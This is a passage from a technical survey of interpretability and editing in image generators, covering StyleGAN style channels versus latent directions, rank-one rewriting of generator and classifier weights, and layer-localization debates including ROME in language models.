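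The row for objects is based on a classifier of room types, so it concerns sets of furniture more than single objects. When Yang and colleagues turned living rooms into bedrooms, sofas became beds and pillows, while ceilings and floors mostly stayed the same. When they turned bedrooms into dining rooms, beds became tables and chairs, but a lamp could stay in place. This fits the dissection of Progressive GANs, where object units were most common in the middle layers, but it doesn't show which layers control the lamp. "Layout" here means only the position of the line where two walls meet, relative to the centre of the picture. The method had no measure of layout for outdoor scenes.

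Faces show a similar order. With an 18-layer StyleGAN, Shen and colleagues moved along each direction at a few layers at a time and recorded the rise in the attribute's score:

| Layers moved | Pose | Eyeglasses | Gender | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
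| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Pose depends mostly on the first two layers, while age depends on at least six. Applying a direction to fewer layers can also reduce its unwanted effects. One GANSpace component turned the head and changed the person's apparent gender, but applying it to only the first three layers gave a purer rotation.

### Scoring the axes of each space

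A direction restricted to a few layers still changes hundreds of units. To test whether single styles make better controls, Wu and colleagues compared the spaces using three scores, known as DCI, that each have a maximum of 1. They generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with classifiers for 31 attributes, and trained regressors to predict each attribute from the numbers in each space. *Disentanglement* is high if each number helps predict at most one attribute. *Completeness* is high if each attribute depends on at most one number. *Informativeness* is the accuracy of the predictions.

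| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S contain nearly the same information about the attributes, but S separates it more cleanly among its coordinates. However, the scores measure individual coordinates, not the best directions in each space. Härkönen and colleagues point out that the axes of Z are no better than random directions, because Z's distribution is the same in every direction. Z's low scores are therefore expected. InterFaceGAN doesn't use the axes of Z or W, so the scores don't apply to its directions.

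A style can also predict grey hair without having any effect on hair, because all styles come from the same 512 numbers. Wu and colleagues partly addressed this concern in a second comparison, generating faces from a different random $w$ at each layer, which makes the styles of layers with different vectors independent. S still scored higher than W+, with 0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 against 0.64 for completeness. The size of S cannot explain its lead, because W+ has slightly more numbers. Styles within a layer remained correlated, so only changing them one at a time can establish what each does.

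### Channels that change one region

Unlike dissection, which starts from where a unit is active, Wu and colleagues' next test looked at where a style affects the picture. For each style, they used backpropagation to compute a gradient map, which shows how strongly each part of the picture would respond to a tiny change in that style. They then ran the following test on 1,000 pictures:

1. Reduce the gradient map to a 32×32 grid and label each square with a region such as hair or mouth, using a segmentation network.
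2. For each region, keep the squares with the strongest gradients, as many as the region itself contains.
3. Count the kept squares that lie inside the region and divide by the square of the region's size.
4. Record the region with the highest result.

A style counts as *locally active* if the same region scores highest in most pictures and does so at least twice as often as the runner-up. Dividing the number of matching squares by the region's squared size favours small regions. If 150 of 200 hair squares match, the score is 150/40,000, or about 0.004. If 15 of 20 mouth squares match, the share is the same but the score is ten times higher.

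| Generator | Styles tested | Locally active | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | bed |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers. None of the 3,040 channels in the colour branches had a local effect. The figure for bedrooms may be low partly because the beds in the training photographs, unlike the faces, are not carefully aligned.

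A localised style channel doesn't always make a meaningful change. Wu and colleagues changed the ten most localised channels for each region of the face and judged the results themselves. They could name the effect of all ten eyebrow channels and nine of the ten hair channels, but only four of the ten ear channels. Those four included separate controls for the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. A latent direction that changes thousands of units would be unlikely to have such a narrow effect.

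*Network Bending* (Broad, Leymarie and Grierson, 2021) gives a much less favourable account. It reports that changing individual features in models such as StyleGAN2 does not normally do anything meaningful, because the models are redundant, so Broad and colleagues group features into clusters. The two accounts can be reconciled because Wu and colleagues searched for the exceptions. More than two thirds of the face channels and nine tenths of the bedroom channels failed their test, so changing a bedroom channel picked at random would probably have no meaningful effect.

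### Finding a channel from a few examples

Someone who wants to turn hair grey needs to know which of the 6,048 channels to change. Wu and colleagues start from the styles of some grey-haired faces. They express each style as a number of standard deviations above or below its average over all generated faces, then take the mean $\mu^e_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma^e_u$ of these values over the examples. The relevance of channel $u$ is

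$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

If a channel's values in the grey-haired faces average two standard deviations above the overall average, with a spread of 0.5, its relevance is 4. If the spread is 2, its relevance is 1, because many grey-haired faces have ordinary values.

They ranked the channels for 26 attributes, using 1,000 examples per attribute, and tried the top 30 channels for each. They found at least one clean single-channel control for 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick, eyeglasses and grey hair. For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked channel worked. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, just 20 examples put a working channel in the top five more than 92% of the time, provided the search covered only channels active in the right region. InterFaceGAN needs about 10,000 faces with the attribute and 10,000 without it.

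The method found nothing for the other ten attributes, such as "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". The search failed for two of them, arched and bushy eyebrows, because the gradient test had already found channels for both. Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each have their own channel, and Wu and colleagues conclude that only a combination of channels can control age. The same channels look neatly separated if the list of attributes contains "wrinkles" and "grey hair" instead of "young", so whether the generator represents age well or badly depends on the list.

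### Side effects on other attributes

The fairest comparison uses each method's own best control. Wu and colleagues took directions from InterFaceGAN and GANSpace and single channels from S, and adjusted the size of each edit until it had the same effect on a classifier for the target attribute. They then measured how far the other attributes had moved. They call this measure *Attribute Dependency*, or AD:

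$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the target, $\Delta l_i$ is the size of the change in the raw output of the classifier for attribute $i$, $\sigma(l_i)$ is that output's standard deviation, and $k$ is the number of other attributes. Suppose that greying the hair changes the output for age by 0.6 standard deviations and the output for glasses by 0.3, and leaves the other 28 unchanged. The mean-AD is 0.9/30, or 0.03. The mean can hide one large side effect, so Wu and colleagues also report the maximum, which is 0.6 in this example.

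The test used 3,000 faces and three attributes (gender, grey hair and lipstick), with edits ranging from a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one. The results were plotted as curves, without a table. For all three attributes, the single channels had a lower mean-AD than both kinds of direction at every strength, and also a lower maximum. The single channels also changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network. In the example pictures, InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes produced a different person, and GANSpace's grey-hair edit aged the face.

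Classifiers make errors, such as missing lipstick on a man. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring changes in the classifier's output rather than its sign, and by recording how much the output varied when they changed only the generator's random noise. The choice of attributes is a bigger weakness, because all three are among the 16 that have their own channel. The result shows that a single channel is the cleaner control where one exists. The comparison leaves out attributes such as "young", for which the alternative to a direction is a hand-made combination of channels.

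### Directions confined to a region

Later methods kept the latent direction but tried to limit where it acts. Pajouheshgar, Zhang and Süsstrunk (2021), in *Optimizing Latent Space Directions For GAN-based Local Image Editing*, search for a direction $u$ whose effect on the feature maps falls mostly inside one region. If $r$ is a layer's feature map before the edit, $r'$ the feature map after it, and $m$ a segmentation network's mask for the region, the score for that layer is

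$$LS(u) = \frac{\sum m \odot |r - r'|^2}{\sum |r - r'|^2}$$

A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the squared change lies inside the region. Gradient ascent adjusts the direction to raise the sum of the scores over all layers. This takes about two minutes per region, which Pajouheshgar and colleagues estimate is a thousand times faster than computing gradients for every style channel. The direction can lie in any of the four spaces, including S, where it is a weighted combination of channels.

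Pajouheshgar and colleagues compared their edits with single-channel edits on mouths and hair, matching the overall visual difference from the original. Small edits looked good with both methods, but as the edits grew, only the single channels distorted the face. Pajouheshgar and colleagues attribute this to the gradient maps, which are accurate only for tiny changes. But Wu and colleagues used gradients only to select channels, and made the edits by running the full generator. A simpler explanation is that one channel has to go far outside its normal range to change a picture as much as many channels can together. The evidence is a handful of example pictures, and the AD results cover moderate edits, so the comparison doesn't overturn them.

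Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, need neither a segmentation network nor training. The user draws a rough box around, say, the mouth in one generated picture. The program computes two tables of derivatives, $J_f$ for the pixels inside the box and $J_b$ for those outside, which give each pixel's response to each latent number. It then looks for the direction with the highest ratio of change inside to change outside:

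$$n^* = \arg\max_n \frac{n^{T}J_f^{T}J_f\,n}{n^{T}J_b^{T}J_b\,n}$$

A direction that changes the box by 4 and the rest of the image by 1 scores 4, while one that changes both by 9 scores only 1. Like SeFa, the method solves an eigenvector problem, but SeFa maximises the change in styles regardless of where it appears in the image. Boxes around the eyes produced directions that close them or turn the gaze aside, and a box around the mouth produced directions that add lipstick or close the mouth. These directions also worked on other faces. In BigGAN, a box around a whole bird produced a direction that changed its pose and barely affected the grass or branch behind it.

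The bird example shows that a direction can be local and still coordinate many units, which a change of pose probably requires. Most direct comparisons of channels and directions appear to date from these years. A 2025 survey by De Mitri and colleagues still presents GANSpace as a way to get more interpretable control and more varied pictures.

### Pose, place and photographs

InterFaceGAN, GANSpace and SeFa all found latent directions for pose, but no published style channel turns a head or moves the corner of a room. Such channels may still exist. Wu and colleagues did not test for pose, and their gradient test would reject a channel that moved the whole head, because its effect would not stay in one region. Changing each style channel in the first few layers and measuring the angle of the face could settle the question.

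Neither a style channel nor a latent direction lets the user choose where in the image an edit applies. A style channel for trees would affect the trees on both sides of a church, whereas dissection can add a tree only on the left by forcing units on at chosen locations.

A direction's effect also depends on the picture. Härkönen and colleagues found a direction that adds wrinkles to adult faces but does almost nothing to a child's, and lipstick directions had little effect on men. Moving along a direction changes the styles by the same amount each time, so the difference must come from how the layers respond, much as it does when an attempt to add a door to the sky fails.

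Single-channel edits work least well on photographs. Wu and colleagues inverted photographs in W, W+ and S. Fitting all the styles in S reproduced them most closely, and fitting in W least closely. When the same edit was applied to each version, W gave the best results and S the worst, with obvious artifacts. The fit in S had used combinations of styles that the generator never produces by itself. Starting from an encoder's estimate in S and then fitting for only 50 steps avoided most of these artifacts. Single channels therefore give clean edits only near the combinations of styles that the generator learned to use.

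Wu and colleagues suggested looking next for directions that combine several channels. Researchers working on diffusion models later turned to a related option, sparse features, each a learned combination of units.

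## Rewriting a generator's rules by changing one layer's weights

Edits that use a latent direction or a style channel change one picture at a time. To put hats on horses, a user would have to repeat the edit for every new picture, and a generator that never draws horses in hats may have no direction that adds them. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead changed the generator's weights so that every later picture follows the new rule. Bau's blog post of the same title (2020) compared GANPaint to editing one record in a database, and rewriting to editing a program's logic.

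To change a generator's rules, Bau and colleagues restricted the edit to one layer, and within that layer to one or a few directions. StyleGAN2 has 30 million weights, so if all of them were trained to reproduce a few hand-altered pictures while leaving its other pictures alone, the generator could match those examples without learning anything that carries over to other pictures.

### A layer as a memory

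Their choice of direction comes from an idea of the 1970s, that any matrix can serve as a memory. Multiplying the matrix $W$ by a *key* $k$ gives the *value* stored under that key, $v = Wk$. If the keys are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

returns every value exactly, because all the other terms cancel. With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values 5 and 7, for example, the matrix is (5, 7). A matrix with $N$ columns has room for only $N$ perpendicular keys. It can hold more keys if they need not be perpendicular, but the values it returns are then approximate, and the best matrix is the one with the smallest total squared error.

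A convolutional layer fits this description once its weights are rearranged. For a layer that turns 512 units into 256 with a 3×3 window, the key is the list of 512 numbers at one location of the incoming featuremap. The value is the 3×3 patch that this location contributes to the output, with 256 numbers in each square, or 2,304 in all. The weights form a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns. The layer adds up the overlapping patches from neighbouring locations, which is the same arithmetic as before the rearrangement.

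Bau and colleagues found that one key tends to match similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers. When they set the features everywhere else to zero and ran the later layers on a single value, those layers produced a small piece of an object. In these terms, a rule such as "towers end in a point" is a link between a key for tower tops and a value for points. Changing the rule means storing a new value under the same key.

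### Deriving the update

Put all the keys that the layer normally receives into the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values into the columns of $V$. If the original weights $W_0$ minimise the squared error $\|V - WK\|^2$, they satisfy

$$W_0 KK^T = VK^T$$

The new weights $W_1$ should also keep this error as small as possible, but they must return the wanted value $v_*$ for the chosen key $k_*$. Minimising the error under the condition $W_1k_* = v_*$ adds one term, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

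$$W_1 KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Replace $VK^T$ with $W_0KK^T$, write $C$ for $KK^T$, and multiply both sides by $C^{-1}$ from the right:

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one update. The row vector depends on the key and on $C$, but not on the new value. The condition $W_1k_* = v_*$ then determines the column vector:

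$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

$C$ is the second moment of the keys, a table of how large each number in a key usually is and how the numbers vary together. Dividing $C$ by the number of keys makes it an average but doesn't change the update, because $\Lambda$ rescales to compensate.

Take an invented layer whose keys have two numbers and whose values have one. Its ordinary keys are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which occur equally often, so the average $C$ is diag(4, 1). The original weights are (1, 0). The key $k_*$ = (1, 1) has the value 1, and the user wants it to have the value 3. The direction $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), $\Lambda$ is 2/1.25 = 1.6, and the new weights are (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (1.4, 1.6). An edit without $C$ would move the weights along $k_*$ itself:

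| | Weights | Value of (1, 1) | Value of (2, 1) | Value of (2, −1) | Expected squared change for ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Edit with $C$ | (1.4, 1.6) | 3 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Edit without $C$ | (2, 1) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Both edits produce the value the user wants, but the one with $C$ changes the ordinary keys' values less. The first number in those keys is large, so changing the first weight changes their values a lot. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ reduces this effect by putting most of the change in the second weight.

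This protects common keys on average, but a rare key's value can change more than it would without $C$. The value of (0, 1), for example, rises by 1.6 with $C$ and by only 1 without it. The formula also implies that changing some rules disturbs ordinary keys more than changing others. Raising the value of (0, 1) by 2 causes an expected squared change of at least 4 in the values of ordinary keys. The same increase for (1, 0), which points in the more common direction, causes at least 16. An object whose features are unlike everything else in the pictures should therefore be the easiest to rewrite.

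### Copy, paste and context

A real layer also has a bias, an activation function and, in StyleGAN2, styles and a rescaling step, so no formula gives $\Lambda$ exactly. Bau and colleagues kept the direction $d = C^{-1}k_*$ and found $\Lambda$ by gradient descent:

$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_\Lambda \|v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^T)\|$$

Here $f$ is the complete layer. In the layer with 512 incoming units, limiting the update to one direction leaves 2,304 numbers to adjust instead of 1,179,648 weights. An object usually covers several locations and so has several keys, and the update can then use a few directions. The version used for most tests changes all the layer's weights by gradient descent and, every ten steps, removes any change outside the permitted directions.

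The user sees none of this. In the example with the hats, the interface asks for three actions:

1. **Copy.** The user paints over a rider's helmet in one generated picture. The layer's output there becomes the wanted value.
2. **Paste.** The user places the helmet on a horse's head in another picture. The features that enter the layer there become the keys.
3. **Context.** The user marks the heads of a few more horses. The program rescales their keys by $C^{-1/2}$, so that common features do not dominate, and finds the direction that preserves most of what was marked.

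An edit takes about eight seconds on one graphics processor. After an edit, the generator produced images of horses wearing hats, and this worked for horses of different shapes and in different poses. The original generator had never produced such images, and its training photographs contained no horses wearing hats.

Other edits lengthened horses' tails and removed earrings. An edit with ten directions removed trees in front of churches, but the generator could still draw trees beside them. An edit with three directions removed most glasses from faces but sometimes left the side pieces or the distortion from the lenses. The example galleries are a favourable sample, because each contains the 12 pictures out of 1,000 that best matched the context direction.

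### Domes, spires and smiles

For a fairer test, Bau and colleagues applied saved edits to 10,000 random pictures. In a StyleGAN2 trained on churches, they changed the seventh of 14 convolutional layers to replace domes with spires or with trees. They used a segmentation network to count the dome pixels that had changed to the wanted class. They measured unwanted changes outside the domes with LPIPS, a score of how much two pictures differ in an image classifier's internal features. Online workers also judged whether pictures edited with an alternative method looked more realistic than those edited with the main method, making 1,000 judgements per comparison.

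| Method | Dome pixels changed, spires | Dome pixels changed, trees | Change elsewhere, spires (LPIPS) | Judgements that preferred the alternative, spires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 92.03% | 48.65% | 0.02 | |
| $\Lambda$ adjusted directly | 80.03% | 59.43% | 0.10 | 53.7% |
| Direction from a single picture | 90.14% | 39.72% | 0.04 | 48.8% |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 41.32% | 0.29 | 38.1% |
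| Fine-tuning of all weights | 41.16% | 10.16% | 0.36 | 27.1% |
| Pixels copied to matching places | 69.99% | 46.44% | 0.08 | 8.9% |
| Unaltered generator | | | | 63.8% |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the theory. Editing the same layer without restricting the direction changed fewer domes and did far more damage elsewhere, so the directions from $C^{-1}k_*$ help keep an edit narrow. Adjusting $\Lambda$ directly turned more domes into trees than the main method did, and the workers found its spires slightly more realistic. They also preferred the unaltered churches to the edited ones, so adding spires made the images somewhat less realistic. Bau and colleagues left out realism judgements for the trees, because a tree growing out of a tower is meant to look unreal.

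The gap between 92% for spires and 49% for trees does not necessarily mean that spires were easier. The spire edit used ten directions and the tree edit only one. The test for spires was also easier to pass. A dome pixel counted as changed if the segmentation network labelled it as building, so a plain roof would have passed. For trees, the network had to detect a tree on top of a building, where trees very rarely grow.

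The smile edit was the weakest. The original face generator already produced smiles in 78.37% of pictures, and the edit raised this to 84.37%, equivalent to converting about 28% of the unsmiling faces. Fine-tuning all the weights reached 85.78%, and copying the pixels of a smiling mouth reached 94.81%. But the rank-restricted edit hardly changed the rest of the face, with an LPIPS of 0.04, compared with 0.40 for fine-tuning and 0.32 for copying. Workers preferred the fine-tuned faces to those from the rank-restricted edit in only 8.7% of comparisons, and the copied mouths in 9.8%. Comparisons between the rank-restricted edit and the unaltered faces were nearly even, at 50.9%.

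Bau and colleagues do not report how many of their attempted edits failed. MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* mentions that some did, and that some rules seemed impossible to edit.

### Watermarks: one direction against sixty units

Some of the churches had faint text across the middle or along the bottom, which the generator had learned from watermarked photographs. This allowed a direct contest between rewriting and ablation. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten pictures and ranked units by how strongly they were associated with the marked areas. According to Bau's slides, the top 30 were in layer5. They then counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

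| | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered generator | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units at zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units at zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units began to change the churches themselves. The rank-one update removed all the text and altered the scenes little, although Bau and colleagues judged this from example pictures rather than measuring it. The update also relied on ablation, since its target was one picture in which zeroing the 30 units had removed the text.

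Zeroing a unit turns it off everywhere, including places where it helps to draw a wall. A rank-one update instead changes the value at each location by $\Lambda\,(d^Tk)$, so its effect depends on how closely the key $k$ there matches the direction $d$. If a unit is active on both text and stonework, but in different combinations with other units, the update can change the text without changing the stonework.

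This suggests that the generator encodes watermarks in a combination of units, which a list of the units involved describes poorly. Linear classifiers had also detected objects better from weighted sums of units than from single units. But the comparison was slightly uneven, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their association with the text, without the search for a large causal effect that they had used in 2018. A better choice of 30 units might have removed more of the bottom text.

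### Reversing the reflections in a kitchen

In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, switching on window units in a wall also brightened the reflections on shiny tabletops. This dependence between two distant places looks more like a rule than the shape of a tower does. Bau and colleagues set out to reverse it:

1. They generated 15 kitchens twice, once with the window units switched on and once with them switched off.
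2. A user marked the areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed between the two versions.
3. Gradient descent changed one layer's weights so that these areas became dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. Every ten steps, the program reduced the change to rank one.
4. They repeated this for each layer and kept the result with the lowest error, which was for layer6.

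After the edit, adding a window dimmed the tabletop and removing one brightened it. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often this happened in new kitchens. The experiment also doesn't test the formula for the direction, because the optimisation found the direction without it.

It also doesn't show where the edit takes effect. Information about the window may already have reached the tabletop by layer6, and the edited weights may reverse its effect there. Or the edit may change the features at the window, and later layers may carry that change across the room. Applying the edited weights only at the tabletop, and then only at the window, would distinguish between the two.

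### New shapes for bicycles, cats and houses

In the 2020 method, a person must choose what to copy and where to paste it. *CreativeGAN* (Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari, 2021) automated these choices for a StyleGAN2 trained on bicycle designs. It scored 1,000 generated bicycles by how much they differed from existing designs, found the part responsible in the most unusual ones, and rewrote the generator to use that part more widely. Updating layer 8 transferred unusual handlebars cleanly. Updating layer 6 transferred unusual frames, but often with slightly distorted wheels, and the most extreme frame left some bicycles without a saddle. Rashad and colleagues attribute this to features that the frame and wheels share. The handlebars have fewer connections to the rest of the bicycle.

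Copying also limits users to shapes the generator can already produce. *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (Wang, Bau and Zhu, 2022) lets them create new ones. The user drags points on up to ten generated pictures, for instance to stretch a cat's ears, and the program trains the generator to produce the edited versions from the same latent vectors.

With so few examples, the generator tends to memorise them. Wang and colleagues countered this with style mixing. They kept the numbers that control the early layers, and so the shape, but drew new ones for the later layers, which control colour and texture. The same stretch then applies to a cat with different fur, so each hand-made example supplies an unlimited number of others. They tested the edits on five further hand-edited pictures for each task. The table gives the distance between the outlines in the generated and the hand-edited pictures,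 where lower is better:

| Distance between outlines | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method, rank 50 | 8.98 | 9.27 | 10.84 |
| One layer, rank 50, without style mixing | 6.18 | 4.86 | 5.13 |
| All weights, without style mixing | 7.61 | 5.28 | 6.71 |
| One layer, rank 50, with style mixing | 5.07 | 3.87 | 5.19 |
| All weights, with style mixing | 4.49 | 3.23 | 4.63 |

The 2020 method did badly because its training objective suits copied objects, not new outlines. In the other rows, the restricted update beat training all the weights for all three subjects without style mixing. Adding style mixing reversed that result for all three, and training all the weights then damaged the rest of the picture about as little as the restricted update did. The restriction therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping the generator from memorising the examples. Memorisation may also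 explain the poor result for full fine-tuning on domes in 2020, in which case that result is weak evidence about where the generator stores its rules.

Wang and colleagues still used the restricted update for most of their pictures because it takes 0.6 megabytes to store, compared with 60 megabytes for all the weights. Small files are convenient because users can combine edits by adding their weight changes together. For example, adding the change for rabbit-like cats to the change for curly ears produced rabbit-like cats with curly ears.

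### Rules in classifiers

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, including Bau, applied the method to image classifiers. They wanted a classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, which were rare in its training photographs. They took one photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They then used the snow's features as the keys and the original road's features as the wanted values, so that the edited layer would treat snow as road.

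Editing with this single artificial example reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example did not help. The edit could have reduced accuracy on classes for which snow is a useful clue, such as skis. On 246 test photographs that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three more errors.

A second edit dealt with a known weakness of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written labels. Sticking a paper with the word "iPod" on a household object made CLIP classify the object as an iPod. The edit mapped the features of the word to those of a blank area, which corrected every such error in the test. Fine-tuning also corrected many of them but damaged the model in other ways, for example by linking the word "iPod" with the object in the training picture.

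Santurkar and colleagues then built a large set of artificial tests, such as giving vehicles wooden wheels. They edited a classifier with examples from one class, say cars, and measured the errors on other classes, such as scooters. With three examples, editing often removed more than 20% of these errors. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in the other classes than it corrected. The gains from editing carry over to objects that the edit never used, which is good evidence that the classifier represents wheels in a similar way across classes.

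The memory view fits less well with the finding that the edits worked better when the program matched the features of the whole picture instead of only those at the changed object. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the extra locations help preserve the links that the edit should leave alone, but the term with $C$ was already supposed to do that.

### Which layer to change

The theory gives a direction within a layer but does not determine which layer to edit. Bau and colleagues looked for layers in which neighbouring locations are largely independent, and edited the seventh layer of the church generator and the ninth of the face generator. To change shapes, Wang and colleagues tried the layers in turn. In all three generators, the second layer worked best for coarse changes and the ninth for changes to single parts.

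Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, calculate a score for each layer instead. They worked with classifiers that an attacker had trained to give a wrong answer whenever a small trigger pattern appeared. Their method compares a picture containing the trigger with the same picture without it. It estimates how much each layer contributes to the difference in the answer, and how much of that a rank-one update could correct. It then edits the layer with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats.

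| One clean picture used | Attack succeeds, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.94% | 93.67% | 87.24% | 69.05% |
| Last layer edited | 2.57% | 92.93% | 3.01% | 67.87% |
| Layers chosen by score | 1.34% | 93.65% | 1.61% | 66.77% |

Choosing which layer to edit roughly halved the number of attacks that still succeeded, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet, the larger collection of photographs, by another percentage point. With 20 clean pictures, accuracy recovered to 68.84% and the attack succeeded only 0.12% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe editing the last layer as standard practice and cite the 2020 paper as an example, but Bau and colleagues edited middle layers in that paper.

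Rank-one editing also became a common way to change facts in language models, beginning with ROME, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In language models, the evidence on layers points the other way. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of three models and compared the best fixed layer with the best layer for each fact. On one set of questions, the best fixed layer of GPT-2 XL had a success rate of 99.9%, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The gap was wider on a set of biographies, with 82.6% against 89.0%. The best layer varied between models.

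The two findings are compatible because Datta and colleagues made many edits of the same type in each model, while Yang and colleagues corrected several types of fault in different classifiers. The table above also compares chosen layers with the last layer, which may be a poor choice. The best fixed layer for each classifier would be a stronger baseline.

### Whether the rule was stored there

Antonio Torralba, the senior author of the 2020 paper, told MIT News that the kitchen result suggests learned associations can be "not only located but reversed". But a successful edit is weaker evidence of where an association is located than his comment implies.

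The update can always satisfy the edited example, because $W_1k_* = v_*$ has a solution for every value $v_*$ and every nonzero key $k_*$. The derivation also doesn't require the layer to have learned anything. Even a layer with random weights returns $W_0k$ for each key $k$, so one can define these outputs as the stored values, and the same update changes them as little as possible.

The edit's effect on other pictures is more informative. The spire edit changed most domes in 10,000 churches and left the surroundings almost untouched, so the keys at domes must be similar across churches and different from the keys elsewhere. But the keys are features that enter the layer, so this would be equally true if earlier layers had already determined that a dome goes on the tower and the edited layer only passed this on.

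A similar objection applies to reversing a rule, because an edit can override the rule without changing it. Suppose a window raises the brightness of the tabletop by 1 through several layers. If an update subtracts 2 whenever there is a window, the window now darkens the tabletop by 1, but everything that produced the original brightening is still there.

Researchers have tested the link between editing and storage most thoroughly in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. To locate each fact, they scrambled its subject's name, restored the original activations at a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then used ROME to edit the fact at various layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, the layers that restored the answer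 should also be the best ones to edit.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts that the tracing placed more firmly in that layer were slightly harder to change. The average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness. Earlier work had found that a simple edit to 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads made its answers more truthful. The same edit at random heads did little, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were the right location. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The random heads now often did as well as the selected ones, so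 the original contrast had come from using a weak edit. Both sets came close to the results of retraining all the heads, and of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough by themselves.

A rank-one weight edit adds little to the evidence from changing activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves, for one type of layer in language models, that if replacing activations along a single direction changes the output, some rank-one weight edit changes the layer's output in the same way at that point in the text. The edit's existence therefore follows from the activation result and isn't independent evidence for it.

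No comparable study of image generators appears to exist, but one could be done with the kitchen. An experimenter could generate it with and without a window, copy the tabletop's activations from the first run into the second at one layer after another, and record the first layer at which this reproduces the full reflection. The 2020 procedure already measures how well a reversing edit works at each layer. If the edit works best at that same layer, this would strengthen the case for a stored rule. If it works about equally well at many layers, as ROME does, then layer6 was only a convenient place to intervene.

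## Finding and switching off concept features in diffusion models

A GAN makes a picture in one pass through its network, so an experimenter can switch off a unit once and see what disappears. A diffusion model runs the same network many times for each picture, and each pass starts from the previous result.

### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

During training, a program compresses a photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, $z_0$, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

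$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The time $t$ sets the amount of noise. The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and a caption, and typically learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of it, using the network's predictions. A decoder then turns the clean grid into pixels. According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), early versions of Stable Diffusion need tens of denoising steps, for example 50. SDXL Turbo, which learned to imitate a larger model, needs one to four.

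The denoising network is usually a U-Net or a transformer. A U-Net shrinks the grid and then enlarges it, with skip connections that carry features straight from the first half to the second. The prompt enters through *cross-attention*. A text encoder turns the words into vectors, and each location in the grid draws on the vectors most relevant to it. A transformer keeps the grid at one size and passes it through a long chain of blocks.

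Many models run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once with empty text ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_c + \omega(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

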